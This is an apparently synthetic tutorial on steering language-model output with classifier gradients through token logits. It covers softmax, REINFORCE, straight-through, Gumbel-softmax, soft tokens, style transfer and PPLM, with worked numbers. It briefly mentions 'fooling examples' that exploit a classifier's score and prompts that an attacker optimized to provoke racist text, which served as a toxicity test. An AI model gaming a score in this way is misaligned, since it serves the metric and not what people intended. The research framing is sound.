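# Differentiable score losses for steering language model output through token logits

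## Language models, classifiers and the break in the gradient

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text and generates new text by drawing from those probabilities. By default it produces text that resembles its training data, which may not be what its user wants. One way to steer it is to use a second network that rates text, for instance by estimating the probability that a film review is positive. Both networks are differentiable, so in principle one can calculate how to change the numbers behind each word choice to raise the rating. In practice the calculation fails at the step where the language model's numbers are turned into an actual word, and most methods in this field are ways around that problem.

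The running example is a film review that begins "The film was", and the aim is to make it positive.

### From logits to text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A network can't do arithmetic on a word, so an embedding layer turns each token into a list of numbers. Blondel and Roulet (2024), in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, write this step as a matrix product. They represent token j as a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 in position j and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the embedding matrix by that vector picks out column j, the token's embedding.

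The model then turns the embeddings of the text so far into a single vector, and a final matrix turns that vector into one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. They can be negative and they needn't add up to anything. Softmax converts them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and τ is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose that only three tokens could follow "The film was", with logits of 2.0 for "dull", 1.0 for "fine" and 0.5 for "wonderful". Their probabilities are then 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. Halving the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "dull" to 0.84.

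Next the program chooses a token, either the most probable one or a random draw, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It repeats this until it chooses a special end-of-sequence token. The probability of the whole review is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. A review of 100 tokens takes 100 choices, each of which becomes input to all the later ones.

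A text classifier has much the same parts. BERT, the standard example, processes the whole text at once instead of left to right. Every text starts with a special token, and a small output layer turns the final vector at that position into one logit per class. Softmax then gives the class probabilities, say 0.98 for "positive" when the text is "The film was wonderful". That probability is a score, a number that rates a text against a target condition. A reward model, which predicts how highly people or an automatic checker would rate a response, also gives a score, though usually not a probability.

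### Gradients and backpropagation

A derivative measures how fast a function's output changes as one input changes. A function with many inputs has one derivative per input, and the gradient is the list of these derivatives. The gradient points in the direction that increases the output fastest, so gradient descent lowers a loss by repeatedly taking small steps in the opposite direction.

For softmax at temperature 1, the derivative of a token's probability with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.12 for "wonderful". Multiplying this derivative by the change in the logit estimates the change in probability well for small changes, but can be badly off for large ones. Raising the logit by 0.1 should add 0.012 to the probability, which is close to the actual increase. Raising it by 3 should add 0.36 but actually adds 0.63.

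A network is a chain of simple functions, each applied to the output of the previous one. By the chain rule, the derivative of the whole chain is the product of the derivatives of its links. Backpropagation multiplies these derivatives backwards from the loss, which gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every intermediate quantity in one pass. Because the derivatives are multiplied, a single link with a derivative of zero makes the gradient zero for everything before it in the chain.

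### What to minimize

The review should stay likely under the language model while the probability of the positive class goes up. Bayes' rule shows how to combine the two demands. The joint probability of a text and a class factors in two ways:

p(text) × p(class | text) = p(class) × p(text | class)

Dividing by p(class) gives the probability of a text given that it belongs to the class. And p(class), the overall share of positive reviews in what the model writes, is the same for every text, which leaves

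p(text | class) ∝ p(text) × p(class | text)

The language model supplies the first factor and the classifier supplies the second, so nobody has to train a separate model of positive reviews. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) bases its steering method on this decomposition. Its sentiment classifier is a single layer with 100,000 times fewer parameters than the language model. The rule is exact only if the classifier's probabilities are right for the texts it scores, and the probabilities from a classifier trained on human reviews may not be right for generated ones.

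Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a weight λ sets the balance:

L = −log p_LM(text) − λ log p(class | text)

The first term is small for fluent text. The second, the score loss, is small for text that the classifier rates as positive. At λ = 0 the classifier has no effect, and at λ = 1 the loss matches Bayes' rule up to a constant. *∇-Reasoner* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a method for improving a model's mathematical reasoning, minimizes the same kind of loss with a reward in place of the log-probability of a class.

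Some invented numbers for three candidate reviews show what λ does.

| Review | −log p_LM | Probability of "positive" | L at λ = 1 | L at λ = 2 | L at λ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The film was dull." | 20 | 0.05 | 23.0 | 26.0 | 109.9 |
| "The film was slow but moving." | 24 | 0.80 | 24.2 | 24.4 | 30.7 |
| "The film was wonderful wonderful joy." | 30 | 0.999 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |

At λ = 1, the dull review still has the lowest loss. The language model gives it about 55 times the probability of the sensible positive review, while the classifier's probability is only 16 times higher for the positive review. This is a reason to set λ above 1, and at λ = 2 the positive review has the lowest loss. At λ = 30, the babble has the lowest loss by a small margin, because the rise in the classifier's probability from 0.80 to 0.999 takes 6.7 off the loss, while the poorer fluency adds only 6.

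Dathathri and colleagues warn that steering by the classifier alone soon produces "fooling examples", texts that score high but that no person would accept. Wang and colleagues explain that the reward model's rating becomes less meaningful as a text drifts further from what the language model would normally write. The fluency term limits this drift. There is no theoretical rule for choosing λ, and Dathathri and colleagues let the user adjust the strength of control until the trade-off looks acceptable.

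Finding the text with the lowest L is also different from sampling texts in proportion to p(text | class). Methods that sample this way call L an energy and add noise to their gradient steps, a procedure known as Langevin dynamics.

In work on image generation, "score" usually means the gradient of a log-density with respect to the data, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes as a field of arrows pointing towards more probable data. Statisticians mostly use the word for the gradient with respect to a model's parameters. *Statistical Inference via Generative Models* (2026) calls the first the Stein score and the second the Fisher score, and *Bridging data-driven priors via the score function for posterior sampling* (2026) also notes the mismatch. Both are vectors, whereas the score of a film review is a single number from which a gradient is then computed.

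### Where the chain rule breaks

Trying every possible review is hopeless: with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens. A cheap alternative is best-of-N, which samples N reviews and keeps the one with the highest score. Wang and colleagues class this as a zeroth-order method, since it uses only the values of the score. A first-order method uses the gradient too, and so has a direction to move in. To get that direction for the logits, the derivative of the loss has to travel back along this chain:

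logits → chosen token → one-hot vector → embedding → classifier → loss

The gradient of the loss can be computed as far back as the one-hot vectors. The classifier is differentiable in its input embeddings, and the embedding step is a matrix product, so backpropagation gives a gradient value for every vocabulary token at every position. The gradient breaks at the step from the language model's logits to the one-hot vectors.

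Suppose the program always picks the token with the highest logit, an operation called argmax. "Dull" has a logit of 2.0 and "wonderful" has 0.5. Raising the logit of "wonderful" to 0.6, or even 1.9, doesn't change the choice, so the classifier receives the same review and the score stays at 0.05. Just above 2.0, the program picks "wonderful" instead and the score jumps to 0.98. The derivative of the score with respect to this logit is therefore zero on either side of 2.0 and doesn't exist at 2.0.

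*Backpropagating through Structured Argmax using a SPIGOT* (Peng, Thomson and Smith, 2018) describes this break in the gradient for networks that make a hard choice partway through, such as choosing a parse tree for a sentence. The gradient at the input of the choice equals the gradient at its output times the Jacobian of argmax, the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. That Jacobian is zero almost everywhere and undefined at ties, so backpropagation through argmax multiplies even a good classifier gradient by zero.

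Sampling the token at random doesn't give a useful derivative either. One way to sample is to lay the three probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, so that "dull" covers the stretch up to 0.63, "fine" the stretch from there to 0.86 and "wonderful" the rest. The program draws a random number and picks the token whose stretch contains it, so 0.4 gives "dull". A tiny change in the logits moves the boundaries only slightly, so 0.4 still falls in the same stretch and the review is unchanged.

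The average score over all possible draws does vary smoothly, because the probabilities of the draws vary smoothly. Policy gradient methods rely on this. They need only the values of the score, but they have to estimate the average from a limited number of samples, so the estimates are noisy.

The fluency term suffers from the same break, since the language model takes the chosen tokens as input when it predicts the later ones.

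Standard software doesn't fix this. Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *SoftJAX & SoftTorch*, point out that the usual automatic differentiation libraries return zero or undefined gradients for hard operations such as indexing and taking a maximum. They call a gradient informative if it gives a stable local direction that improves the objective, which is a stricter condition than being nonzero. Replacing the hard choice with a smooth one easily produces nonzero gradients, but it is much harder to be sure that following them improves the review.

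The simplest replacement skips the choice. Instead of the embedding of "dull", the classifier receives a soft token, which is a mixture of 0.63 of the embedding of "dull", 0.23 of "fine" and 0.14 of "wonderful". The mixture changes with the logits, and *Drifting Objectives for Refining Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves that any differentiable objective computed from it is differentiable with respect to the logits, provided that the network receiving the mixture is differentiable in its input embeddings.

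However, an ordinary classifier has not been trained on mixtures, because published reviews contain none. *Adversarial Transformer Language Models for Contextual Commonsense Inference* (2023), which joins a text generator to a second language model in this way, acknowledges that the method is approximate because tokens that would not have been chosen still contribute to the input. Two other methods, the straight-through estimator and Gumbel-softmax, handle this mismatch differently.

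### What the gradient can change

With a bridge in place, the gradient can adjust three different things.

One option is to optimize the logits of a single text. Wang and colleagues have the language model write a draft, then treat the draft's logits as free variables and adjust them by gradient descent on the combined loss. The model's weights do not change, so the optimization has to be repeated for each new prompt.

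Another is the model's hidden states, the intermediate vectors from which it computes the logits. Dathathri and colleagues alter the stored vectors that represent the text so far, usually in three to ten small steps per token, and the logits of the next token shift as a result. (Their paper uses "logit vector" for the vector just before the final matrix, one step earlier than the usual meaning.)

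The third is the model's weights, which are changed through training. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) computes the gradient of a frozen reward model with respect to the logits, and uses it to estimate whether making each token of a sampled response more probable would raise the reward. Training takes more work at the outset, but afterwards the model needs no classifier or reward model during generation. However, each new target condition requires more training. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, say that retraining for every new kind of failure is impractical, and give this as a reason to steer during generation instead.

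## 2013–2019: Passing a gradient through a choice of token

By 2019 researchers had four ways to get a usable gradient for the logits despite the hard choice of a token: the policy gradient, the straight-through estimator, Gumbel-softmax and the plain soft token. They differ in bias, the error that remains after averaging over many random draws, and in variance, the spread of single draws around their average.

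A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to compare them. Suppose the next token in the review is "good", "fine" or "bad". To keep the arithmetic short, each embedding e is a single number and the classifier is a sigmoid, σ(e) = 1/(1 + exp(−e)), which gives the probability of the positive class. The loss is L = −log σ(e).

| Token | Logit | Probability | Embedding | Classifier | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
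| good | 0 | 0.090 | +2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| fine | 1 | 0.245 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| bad | 2 | 0.665 | −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 |

A program that samples from these probabilities has an average loss of 1.596. The exact gradient of this average is

∂(average loss)/∂z_i = p_i (L_i − average loss)

This comes to −0.132 for "good", −0.221 for "fine" and +0.353 for "bad", so gradient descent raises "good" and "fine" and lowers "bad", as it should. But Wang and Bui (2026) note in *Beyond ReinMax* that the exact gradient needs one evaluation of the loss per category, which is impractical when the loss is a neural network. Each token is a category here, and a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of them. Because the tokens of a review affect one another, the exact gradient for a whole review would need the loss of every possible review.

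### The policy gradient

The oldest of the four methods is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It draws one token x from the softmax and estimates the gradient as

ĝ_i = L(x) · ∂log p(x)/∂z_i

At temperature 1, the derivative on the right is 1 − p_i for the token drawn and −p_i for every other token. The estimate is unbiased because each draw occurs with probability p(x) and p · ∂log p equals ∂p, so the average over draws is the exact gradient. Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016) point out in *The Concrete Distribution* that the loss need not be differentiable or even continuous, so a person could supply the score.

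But a single draw can give an estimate with the wrong sign. If the program draws "good", the estimate for its logit is 0.127 × 0.910 = +0.116, so gradient descent lowers the logit of the best of the three tokens. Every loss is positive, so the method lowers the logit of whichever token it draws. The average is right only because the method lowers the logit of "bad" more often and by a larger amount.

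The usual remedy is to subtract a constant, called a baseline, from the loss. With the average loss of 1.596 as the baseline, drawing "good" gives −1.337, a strong push upwards, and the variance summed over the three logits falls from 0.47 to 0.30. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) proves that, for units that output 0 or 1, a baseline leaves the estimate unbiased, and derives the constant that gives the lowest variance.

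That is still a lot of noise for three tokens, and the noise is worse for text. In *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) note that the variance grows linearly with the number of dimensions of the sample. A 100-token review also gets only one loss, which doesn't show which token caused it.

### The straight-through estimator

Bengio and colleagues credit the straight-through estimator to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The forward pass makes the hard choice as usual. The backward pass treats the choice as if it had been the identity function, so the gradient at its output becomes the gradient at its input. As *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (2023) explains, this is where the name comes from. For tokens, the common version puts the derivative of softmax in place of the missing derivative:

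ĝ_i = Σ_k (∂L/∂x_k)(∂p_k/∂z_i)

Here x is the one-hot vector of the sampled token, so the classifier receives only real tokens, and one forward and one backward pass are enough.

Bengio and colleagues call the straight-through gradient estimate "clearly" biased. They say that it has the right sign for a single layer of units, but not necessarily after passing back through more layers. They tested it on a network trained to recognize handwritten digits, in which 2,000 gates each decided whether to switch on one hidden unit. About 10% of the gates were open at a time. The straight-through version still had the lowest test error of the seven variants, at 1.39%. The unbiased policy gradient had an error of 1.89% and needed a learning rate 100 times smaller for the gates.

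Wang and Bui attribute the bias to how the straight-through estimator handles differences in loss between pairs of tokens. The exact gradient depends on these differences, but on average the estimator replaces each one with a linear approximation based on the slope of the loss at the token drawn. In the example, the slope at "bad" is −0.881 and "good" is 4 units away, so the predicted drop in loss from switching to "good" is 3.52, while the actual drop is 2.00. The slope at "good" is −0.119, so the predicted increase from switching to "bad" is 0.48, while the actual increase is 2.00.

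A sigmoid curves about as gently as a classifier can. A deep text classifier's output may bend many times between two embeddings, and its slope at one is then a poor guide to its output at the other.

A 2023 refinement called ReinMax uses the average of the slopes at the two tokens. Between "good" and "bad" this gives exactly 2.00. But it can add a lot of noise. On a small autoencoder with a discrete code, Wang and Bui measured a standard deviation of 7.40 for ReinMax and 2.73 for straight-through.

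### Gumbel-softmax

In November 2016 two groups independently proposed the same relaxation, which Jang and colleagues named Gumbel-softmax and Maddison and colleagues named the Concrete distribution. It builds on an old sampling method, the Gumbel-max trick. For each token, the program draws a random number u between 0 and 1, computes G = −log(−log u) and adds G to the logit. Choosing the token with the highest sum is then exactly equivalent to sampling from the softmax distribution.

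For example, random numbers of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 give noise of 2.25, 0.37 and −0.48. Adding the logits 0, 1 and 2 gives 2.25 for "good", 1.37 for "fine" and 1.52 for "bad", so "good" wins, as it does in 9% of draws. All of the randomness is now in G, which does not depend on the logits. The only obstacle left is the argmax, and Gumbel-softmax replaces it with a softmax:

y_i = exp((z_i + G_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((z_j + G_j)/τ)

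With the same noise, y is (0.53, 0.22, 0.26) at τ = 1 and (0.71, 0.12, 0.17) at τ = 0.5. At τ = 0.1, the weight on "good" is 0.999. The classifier receives the average of the token embeddings, weighted by y, and backpropagation computes the gradient of its score with respect to the logits.

*A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) states that this method gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average loss over mixtures, but a biased estimate of the gradient of the average loss over real tokens. Lowering the temperature tends to reduce the bias and raise the variance. At a low temperature, y is almost one-hot on nearly every draw, where softmax is flat and the gradient is close to zero. On the rare draws where two tokens almost tie, y switches steeply from one to the other and the gradient is very large. The variance is high because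 these few draws contribute nearly all of the average gradient, even though that average is about right.

Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it during training to a small value above zero. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) found extreme scatter at low temperatures and a good balance at τ = 0.5 in a simulation model with discrete random events.

A straight-through version passes the winning token to the classifier and uses the derivative of y in the backward pass. According to *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020), this is the most popular member of the straight-through family, which has the advantage of not needing a loss that is defined for mixtures.

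However, the straight-through version keeps some bias even as the temperature approaches zero, as *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), a paper on image generation, argues in a proof sketch. Near a tie, the soft version samples mixtures all along the line between two embeddings, and the slopes along the line add up to the true difference in loss. The straight-through version uses only the slopes at the two ends. In the worked example, its average gradient as the temperature approaches zero is −0.133, −0.211 and +0.345, which is close to the exact values but not equal to them.

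The original experiments used images of handwritten digits. Jang and colleagues trained networks with 20 discrete variables of ten classes each to complete the lower half of a digit from the upper half. The loss on test images was 73.1 with the policy gradient, 61.8 with straight-through, 59.7 with straight-through Gumbel-softmax and 59.0 with Gumbel-softmax. Maddison and colleagues compared their relaxation with VIMCO, a policy gradient method that builds its baseline from several samples. When modelling whole images, VIMCO generally did better for networks with linear layers and the relaxation for non-linear ones.

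It is unclear how much of this applies to token vocabularies. When Maddison and colleagues went from four classes per variable to eight in the same task, the test loss rose slightly, from 86.7 to 87.4. They also warn of an "integrality gap". At high temperatures, a network can learn to encode information in the exact proportions of a mixture, and it loses that information when real choices replace the mixtures. Their conservative guideline is a temperature of at most 1/(n − 1) for n classes. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that would be 0.00002, and hardly any draw would produce a gradient at that temperature. They add that the best temperature is an empirical question.

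### The gradient of a soft token

The plain soft token drops the noise and passes on the average embedding itself:

p = softmax(z/τ), e = Σ_j p_j E_j

where E_j is the embedding of token j. Let g = ∂L/∂e be the gradient that the classifier returns at the mixture. The gradient for the logits follows from the chain rule in two steps. Changing p_j adds more or less of E_j to the mixture, so ∂L/∂p_j = g·E_j. Raising logit z_i raises p_i and takes probability from all the other tokens:

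∂p_i/∂z_i = (p_i/τ)(1 − p_i), and ∂p_j/∂z_i = −(p_i/τ) p_j for any other token j

Multiplying the two and summing over the vocabulary gives

**∂L/∂z_i = (p_i/τ)(g·E_i − Σ_j p_j g·E_j)**

The difference in brackets equals g·(E_i − e), a linear estimate of how the classifier's loss would change if the whole mixture became token i. A token's logit therefore moves in proportion to its current probability and to its advantage over the average. The gradients sum to zero because only differences between logits affect the probabilities.

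In the example, the mixture is e = −1.150 and the classifier gives it 0.240. The slope there is g = −0.760.

| Token | Forecast change in loss | Actual change in loss | Probability | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | −2.39 | −1.30 | 0.090 | −0.215 |
| fine | −0.87 | −0.73 | 0.245 | −0.214 |
| bad | +0.65 | +0.70 | 0.665 | +0.429 |

The forecasts rank the tokens correctly but overestimate "good", which is furthest from the mixture. "Good" has nearly three times the advantage of "fine" but a little over a third of its probability, so their gradients are almost the same.

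A plain soft token involves no random draw, so it has no variance and all of its error is bias. The average gradients show what each method gives up:

| Method | good | fine | bad | Variance of one draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | −0.132 | −0.221 | +0.353 | 0 |
| Policy gradient | −0.132 | −0.221 | +0.353 | 0.47 |
| Policy gradient with baseline | −0.132 | −0.221 | +0.353 | 0.30 |
| Straight-through | −0.204 | −0.202 | +0.406 | 0.03 |
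| Gumbel-softmax, τ near 0 | −0.132 | −0.221 | +0.353 | grows as τ falls |
| Soft token | −0.215 | −0.214 | +0.429 | 0 |

The soft-token gradient is only about 8 degrees off the exact direction. This is an easy case because the classifier is smooth and the embeddings lie on a line.

Even here the classifier rates the mixture differently from real tokens, giving it a probability of 0.240 against their average of 0.281. This difference is the relaxation gap. The mixture scores worse than the real tokens by probability but better by loss, at 1.425 against 1.596. The mixture's probability and loss don't belong to any token the program could print, since no token has an embedding of −1.150. Experiments are needed to find out how real classifiers behave on such inputs.

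A lower temperature brings the mixture closer to a real token. At τ = 0.5, the classifier's output is 0.154 for the mixture and averages 0.176 over tokens drawn from the sharpened probabilities, so the gap is about half as large. But the gradient on "good" shrinks from −0.215 to −0.099, and at τ = 0.1 it is about −0.00000007.

### Two kinds of saturation

Softmax saturates when one token has nearly all the probability, and then almost none of the classifier's gradient reaches the logits, even if the classifier scores another token much better. Suppose the logit of "bad" is 10 instead of 2, at τ = 1. The advantage of "good" grows from 2.39 to 3.52 because the mixture is now further away from it. But the probability of "good" falls to 0.000045, and the gradient on its logit falls to about −0.00016, about 1,300 times smaller. A gradient step with a learning rate of 1 would narrow the gap of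 10 between the two logits by about 0.0005.

Raising the temperature to τ = 5 makes the gradient on "good" larger in magnitude, at −0.055. But "bad" then makes up only 77% of the mixture, while the language model would generate it more than 99.9% of the time, so the gradient is computed for a mixture that doesn't match the text the model would write.

The classifier can saturate as well. If s is the input to its final sigmoid, the slope of the probability σ(s) is σ(1 − σ), while the slope of log σ(s) is 1 − σ.

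| s | σ(s) | Slope of σ(s) | Slope of log σ(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 1.000 |
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| +5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 | 0.0067 |

If the score loss were −σ(s), a thoroughly negative review would get almost no gradient, even though it needs one. Minimizing the negative log-probability, −log σ(s), avoids this by multiplying the slope by 1/σ(s), which is about 150 at s = −5. The slope then vanishes only when the classifier already rates the text as positive and there is little left to gain. The logarithm does not reduce the saturation of softmax, because the factor p_i is the same for either loss.

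### The first uses in text

Hu, Yang and colleagues (*Toward Controlled Generation of Text*, 2017) used soft tokens to train a generator of short film-review sentences. The generator is a recurrent network that generates a sentence from a code. One part of the code sets the sentiment, and the rest covers everything else. A discriminator, here a convolutional sentiment classifier, then rates the sentence. At each step, the generator's probability vector replaces the sampled token, both in the discriminator's input and in the generator's next step. The score loss is the usual one, computed for the requested sentiment. The temperature falls towards zero during training.

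The discriminator trains in alternation with the generator, on labelled sentences and sentences sampled from the generator. The generator also keeps learning to reconstruct real sentences, which makes its output plausible, and the score loss has a weight of only 0.1.

Hu and colleagues trained their model on 1.4 million sentences of at most 15 words. They compared it with a similar model that had no discriminator and learned sentiment only by reconstructing labelled examples. They generated 30,000 sentences with each model and used a separate classifier, which was 90% accurate on a standard test set, to check whether the sentences had the requested sentiment.

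| Sentiment labels used in training | Without discriminator | With discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| 2,837 sentences | 82.2% | 85.1% |
| 250 sentences | 67.9% | 70.7% |
| 2,700 single words | 66.0% | 70.1% |

The gain is consistent but small, at three to four percentage points, and it is a gain in a classifier's scores. Hu and colleagues list some failures, such as "i just think !", but give no measure of fluency.

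In *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer using Language Models as Discriminators*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2018) tested the classifier-guided method on style transfer, turning negative reviews into positive ones, or the reverse, while keeping the rest of their content. The output had the right sentiment 87.7% of the time, but its perplexity was 115.6 for sentences made negative and 239.8 for sentences made positive, compared with 35.8 and 38.8 for real reviews. One output was "maintenance is equally hilarious". Yang and colleagues attributed this to the lack of any mechanism to keep the modified sentence fluent.

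Yang and colleagues then added a language model of the target sentiment as a second source of gradient. It takes Gumbel-softmax mixtures as input, and its loss at each position compares the next mixture with the model's predicted distribution. With both losses, accuracy rose to 91.2% and perplexity fell to 47.0 and 60.9. The language model alone reached only 83.3% accuracy. Adding it to the classifier therefore restored most of the fluency lost to the classifier's gradient. However, the language model favoured short sentences, so they had to keep the length fixed, and it tended to replace rare words with common ones.

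In *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, Havrylov and Titov (2017) tested whether to keep real tokens in the forward pass. One network receives an image and writes a message of up to 14 tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000. A second network reads the message and must pick out the image from among 127 others. The loss measures how well it picks, so the reader serves as the classifier, although it learns along with the writer.

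When Havrylov and Titov trained with Gumbel-softmax mixtures and tested with real tokens, the success rate dropped by up to 20%, which is the integrality gap of Maddison and colleagues in a text-like setting. They therefore switched to the straight-through version, so that the reader received real tokens throughout. The temperature then affected only the backward pass, and the best fixed value was 1.2, which is fairly high. The policy gradient usually needed about five times as many updates to converge. It performed better only when messages were a single token long, and Havrylov and Titov speculate that being unbiased mattered more than having low variance in this easy setting.

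They also checked the direction of the gradient, which few others did at the time. They moved the weights slightly forwards and backwards along the estimated gradient and measured the change in the actual loss. After 400 updates, the estimated direction was within 90 degrees of the true gradient more than 99% of the time. This is good evidence that small steps helped, but 90 degrees is a loose threshold and the test did not cover large steps. The reader had also trained on the writer's own messages, an advantage that a frozen classifier does not have.

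Work on style transfer mostly kept using soft text. Prabhumoye, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2018), in *Style Transfer Through Back-Translation*, copied the falling temperature of Hu and colleagues and built a classifier that accepts both real and soft tokens. Dai, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Style Transformer*, tried Gumbel-softmax and found that it slowed training without improving the results much. They instead fed plain softmax mixtures to the discriminator and back into the generator as its next input.

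On Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, the model's two versions produced the target sentiment 93.7% and 87.7% of the time. Without the discriminator's loss, the figure was 3.3%, because the model copied its input. Nearly all of the change in sentiment therefore came from the gradient through the soft tokens. When people compared outputs for change of sentiment, they preferred the second version's in 48.6% of comparisons, against 16.8% and 13.6% for two earlier systems. On longer sentences from film reviews, they preferred it about as often as the system of Hu and colleagues (29.5% against 30.0%).

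Dai and colleagues also tested a change to the discriminator's training data. In the full system, the examples of correct style include both real sentences and the generator's reconstructions of them, while the generator's rewritten sentences serve as counterexamples. Without the reconstructions, accuracy fell from 93.6% to 46.3% in one version and from 87.6% to 35.6% in the other. A likely reason is that every correct example was then human-written and every counterexample machine-written, so the discriminator could separate them without using sentiment. Its gradient would still have reached the logits, but would have pushed the text towards looking human-written instead of towards the requested sentiment.

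## 2019–2026: A classifier steers a frozen language model one token at a time

The style-transfer systems of 2017 to 2019 trained a text generator to produce a chosen sentiment. Dathathri and colleagues' Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM) instead uses a classifier's gradient to steer GPT-2, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, as it generates text, without changing its weights. Other methods soon achieved similar or better control without gradients, by trying candidate tokens and comparing their scores.

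### How PPLM chooses a token

PPLM changes the hidden states that produce the logits, and not the logits themselves. Each layer of GPT-2 stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every token of the text so far. The earlier text affects later predictions only through these stored vectors, H. PPLM adds an offset ΔH to them, which starts at zero. For the review that begins "The film was", the steps are:

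1. GPT-2 processes the text, which gives H and the ordinary next-token probabilities p.
2. The classifier computes log p(a | text), the log-probability of the target condition a.
3. Backpropagation through the language model gives g, the gradient of this quantity with respect to ΔH.
4. The offset moves along the gradient: ΔH ← ΔH + α g/‖g‖^γ, where α is the step size. Steps 2 to 4 run three times for topics and ten times for sentiment.
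5. GPT-2 runs again with H + ΔH, which gives new logits and modified probabilities p̃.
6. PPLM mixes p̃ with p, draws a token from the ten most probable, appends it and starts again.

For sentiment, γ is 1, so dividing by ‖g‖^γ gives each step length α in every layer, however small the gradient is. This gets around saturation, but a gradient that is mostly error moves the hidden states as far as a good one.

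PPLM keeps the text fluent in two ways. Before taking the gradient, it adds to the objective a penalty, with a weight of 0.01, on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between p̃ and p, which measures how far the modified distribution has moved from the original. Then, in step 6, it samples from a distribution proportional to p̃^0.9 × p^0.1 (the first exponent ranges from 0.8 to 0.95), which is the same as taking a weighted average of the two sets of logits. For example, if p is 0.63 for "dull", 0.23 for "fine" and 0.14 for "wonderful", and the updates change these to 0.30, 0.25 and 0.45, mixing gives 0.33, 0.26 and 0.41.

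PPLM can also generate several whole passages, usually ten, discard the repetitive ones and keep those the classifier scores highest. This is a form of best-of-N that reuses the classifier without its gradient.

### Bags of words and trained classifiers

For topics, the "classifier" is only a list of words. The science list includes "atom", "laboratory" and "experiment". The score is the logarithm of the total probability that GPT-2 gives to the listed words as the next token:

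log p(a | text) = log P, where P = Σ p(w) over the words w in the bag

This score needs no soft token because it is a function of the probabilities. Its derivative with respect to a logit z_i is p_i/P − p_i for a word in the bag and −p_i for any other word. The derivatives for the words in the bag add up to 1 − P, so the signal is strongest when those words are improbable. A classifier's gradient through a soft token instead shrinks in proportion to each token's probability.

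For sentiment, Dathathri and colleagues trained a single-layer classifier on labelled sentences from film reviews. Its input is the average of GPT-2's output vectors over the text. Rating a token that PPLM has not yet chosen requires the vector that GPT-2 would compute after reading that token, so PPLM feeds the soft token, weighted by p̃, back into GPT-2 and gives the resulting vector to the classifier. Dathathri and colleagues describe this estimate as biased, but they reject the policy gradient and Gumbel-softmax because these would slow convergence. The search is also greedy, since it considers only the next token although the classifier rates the whole text.

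### Human ratings and ablations

Dathathri and colleagues compared four variants, with or without the gradient and with or without ranking. For each variant, annotators rated 420 passages on seven topics and 90 passages with a target sentiment. The fluency scale runs from 1 to 5.

| Variant | On topic | Perplexity | Fluency | Right sentiment | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.1% | 39.9 | 3.60 | 19.3% | 42.1 | 3.54 |
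| Ranking only | 15.8% | 38.4 | 3.68 | 41.5% | 44.6 | 3.65 |
| Gradient only | 46.9% | 43.6 | 3.39 | 39.6% | 41.8 | 2.79 |
| Gradient and ranking | 51.7% | 44.0 | 3.52 | 73.7% | 46.6 | 3.29 |

For topics, nearly all of the improvement came from the gradient. For sentiment, ranking alone did slightly better than the gradient alone, and it didn't make the text less fluent. The paper explains that GPT-2 writes negative text fairly often anyway, so a batch of samples is likely to contain some. Selection was also stricter for sentiment, since PPLM kept the best one of ten passages, compared with the best three for topics.

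Used alone, the gradient raised the share of positive passages from 3.7% to 41.5%, but the share of negative ones only from 34.8% to 37.8%. With a third classifier, for clickbait headlines, the share fell from 36.3% to 33.3%. Differences of three points mean little with 45 passages per target. Adding the gradient to ranking helped in all three cases, for example raising the share of negative passages from 54.8% to 72.6%.

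For sentiment passages steered with the gradient alone, perplexity was about the same as for plain GPT-2, but human fluency ratings fell by 0.75 points. For topics, they fell by only 0.21 points. The soft token is one possible reason for the larger drop, but the sentiment runs also used more than three times as many updates and a step size three times as large.

Too large a step ruins the text. With the science word list and the opening "The potato", GPT-2 still wrote sentences at a step size of 0.04, but at 0.05 it soon began to repeat "experiment" without end. The bag-of-words score rises whenever a listed word becomes more probable, even if the text already contains many listed words. Dathathri and colleagues reduced the problem by stopping the updates after 20 tokens and taking smaller steps where a listed word is unlikely.

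They also tried the method on toxic language. With prompts that an attacker had optimized to provoke racist text, the share of toxic passages fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. With three ordinary prompts that each named an ethnic or religious group, the share fell from 10% to 6% for the first and from 12% to 4% for the second, but rose from 8% to 10% for the third.

### Trying the candidates instead

Bayes' rule also works one token at a time:

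p(next token | text so far, a) ∝ p(next token | text so far) × p(a | text so far + next token)^λ

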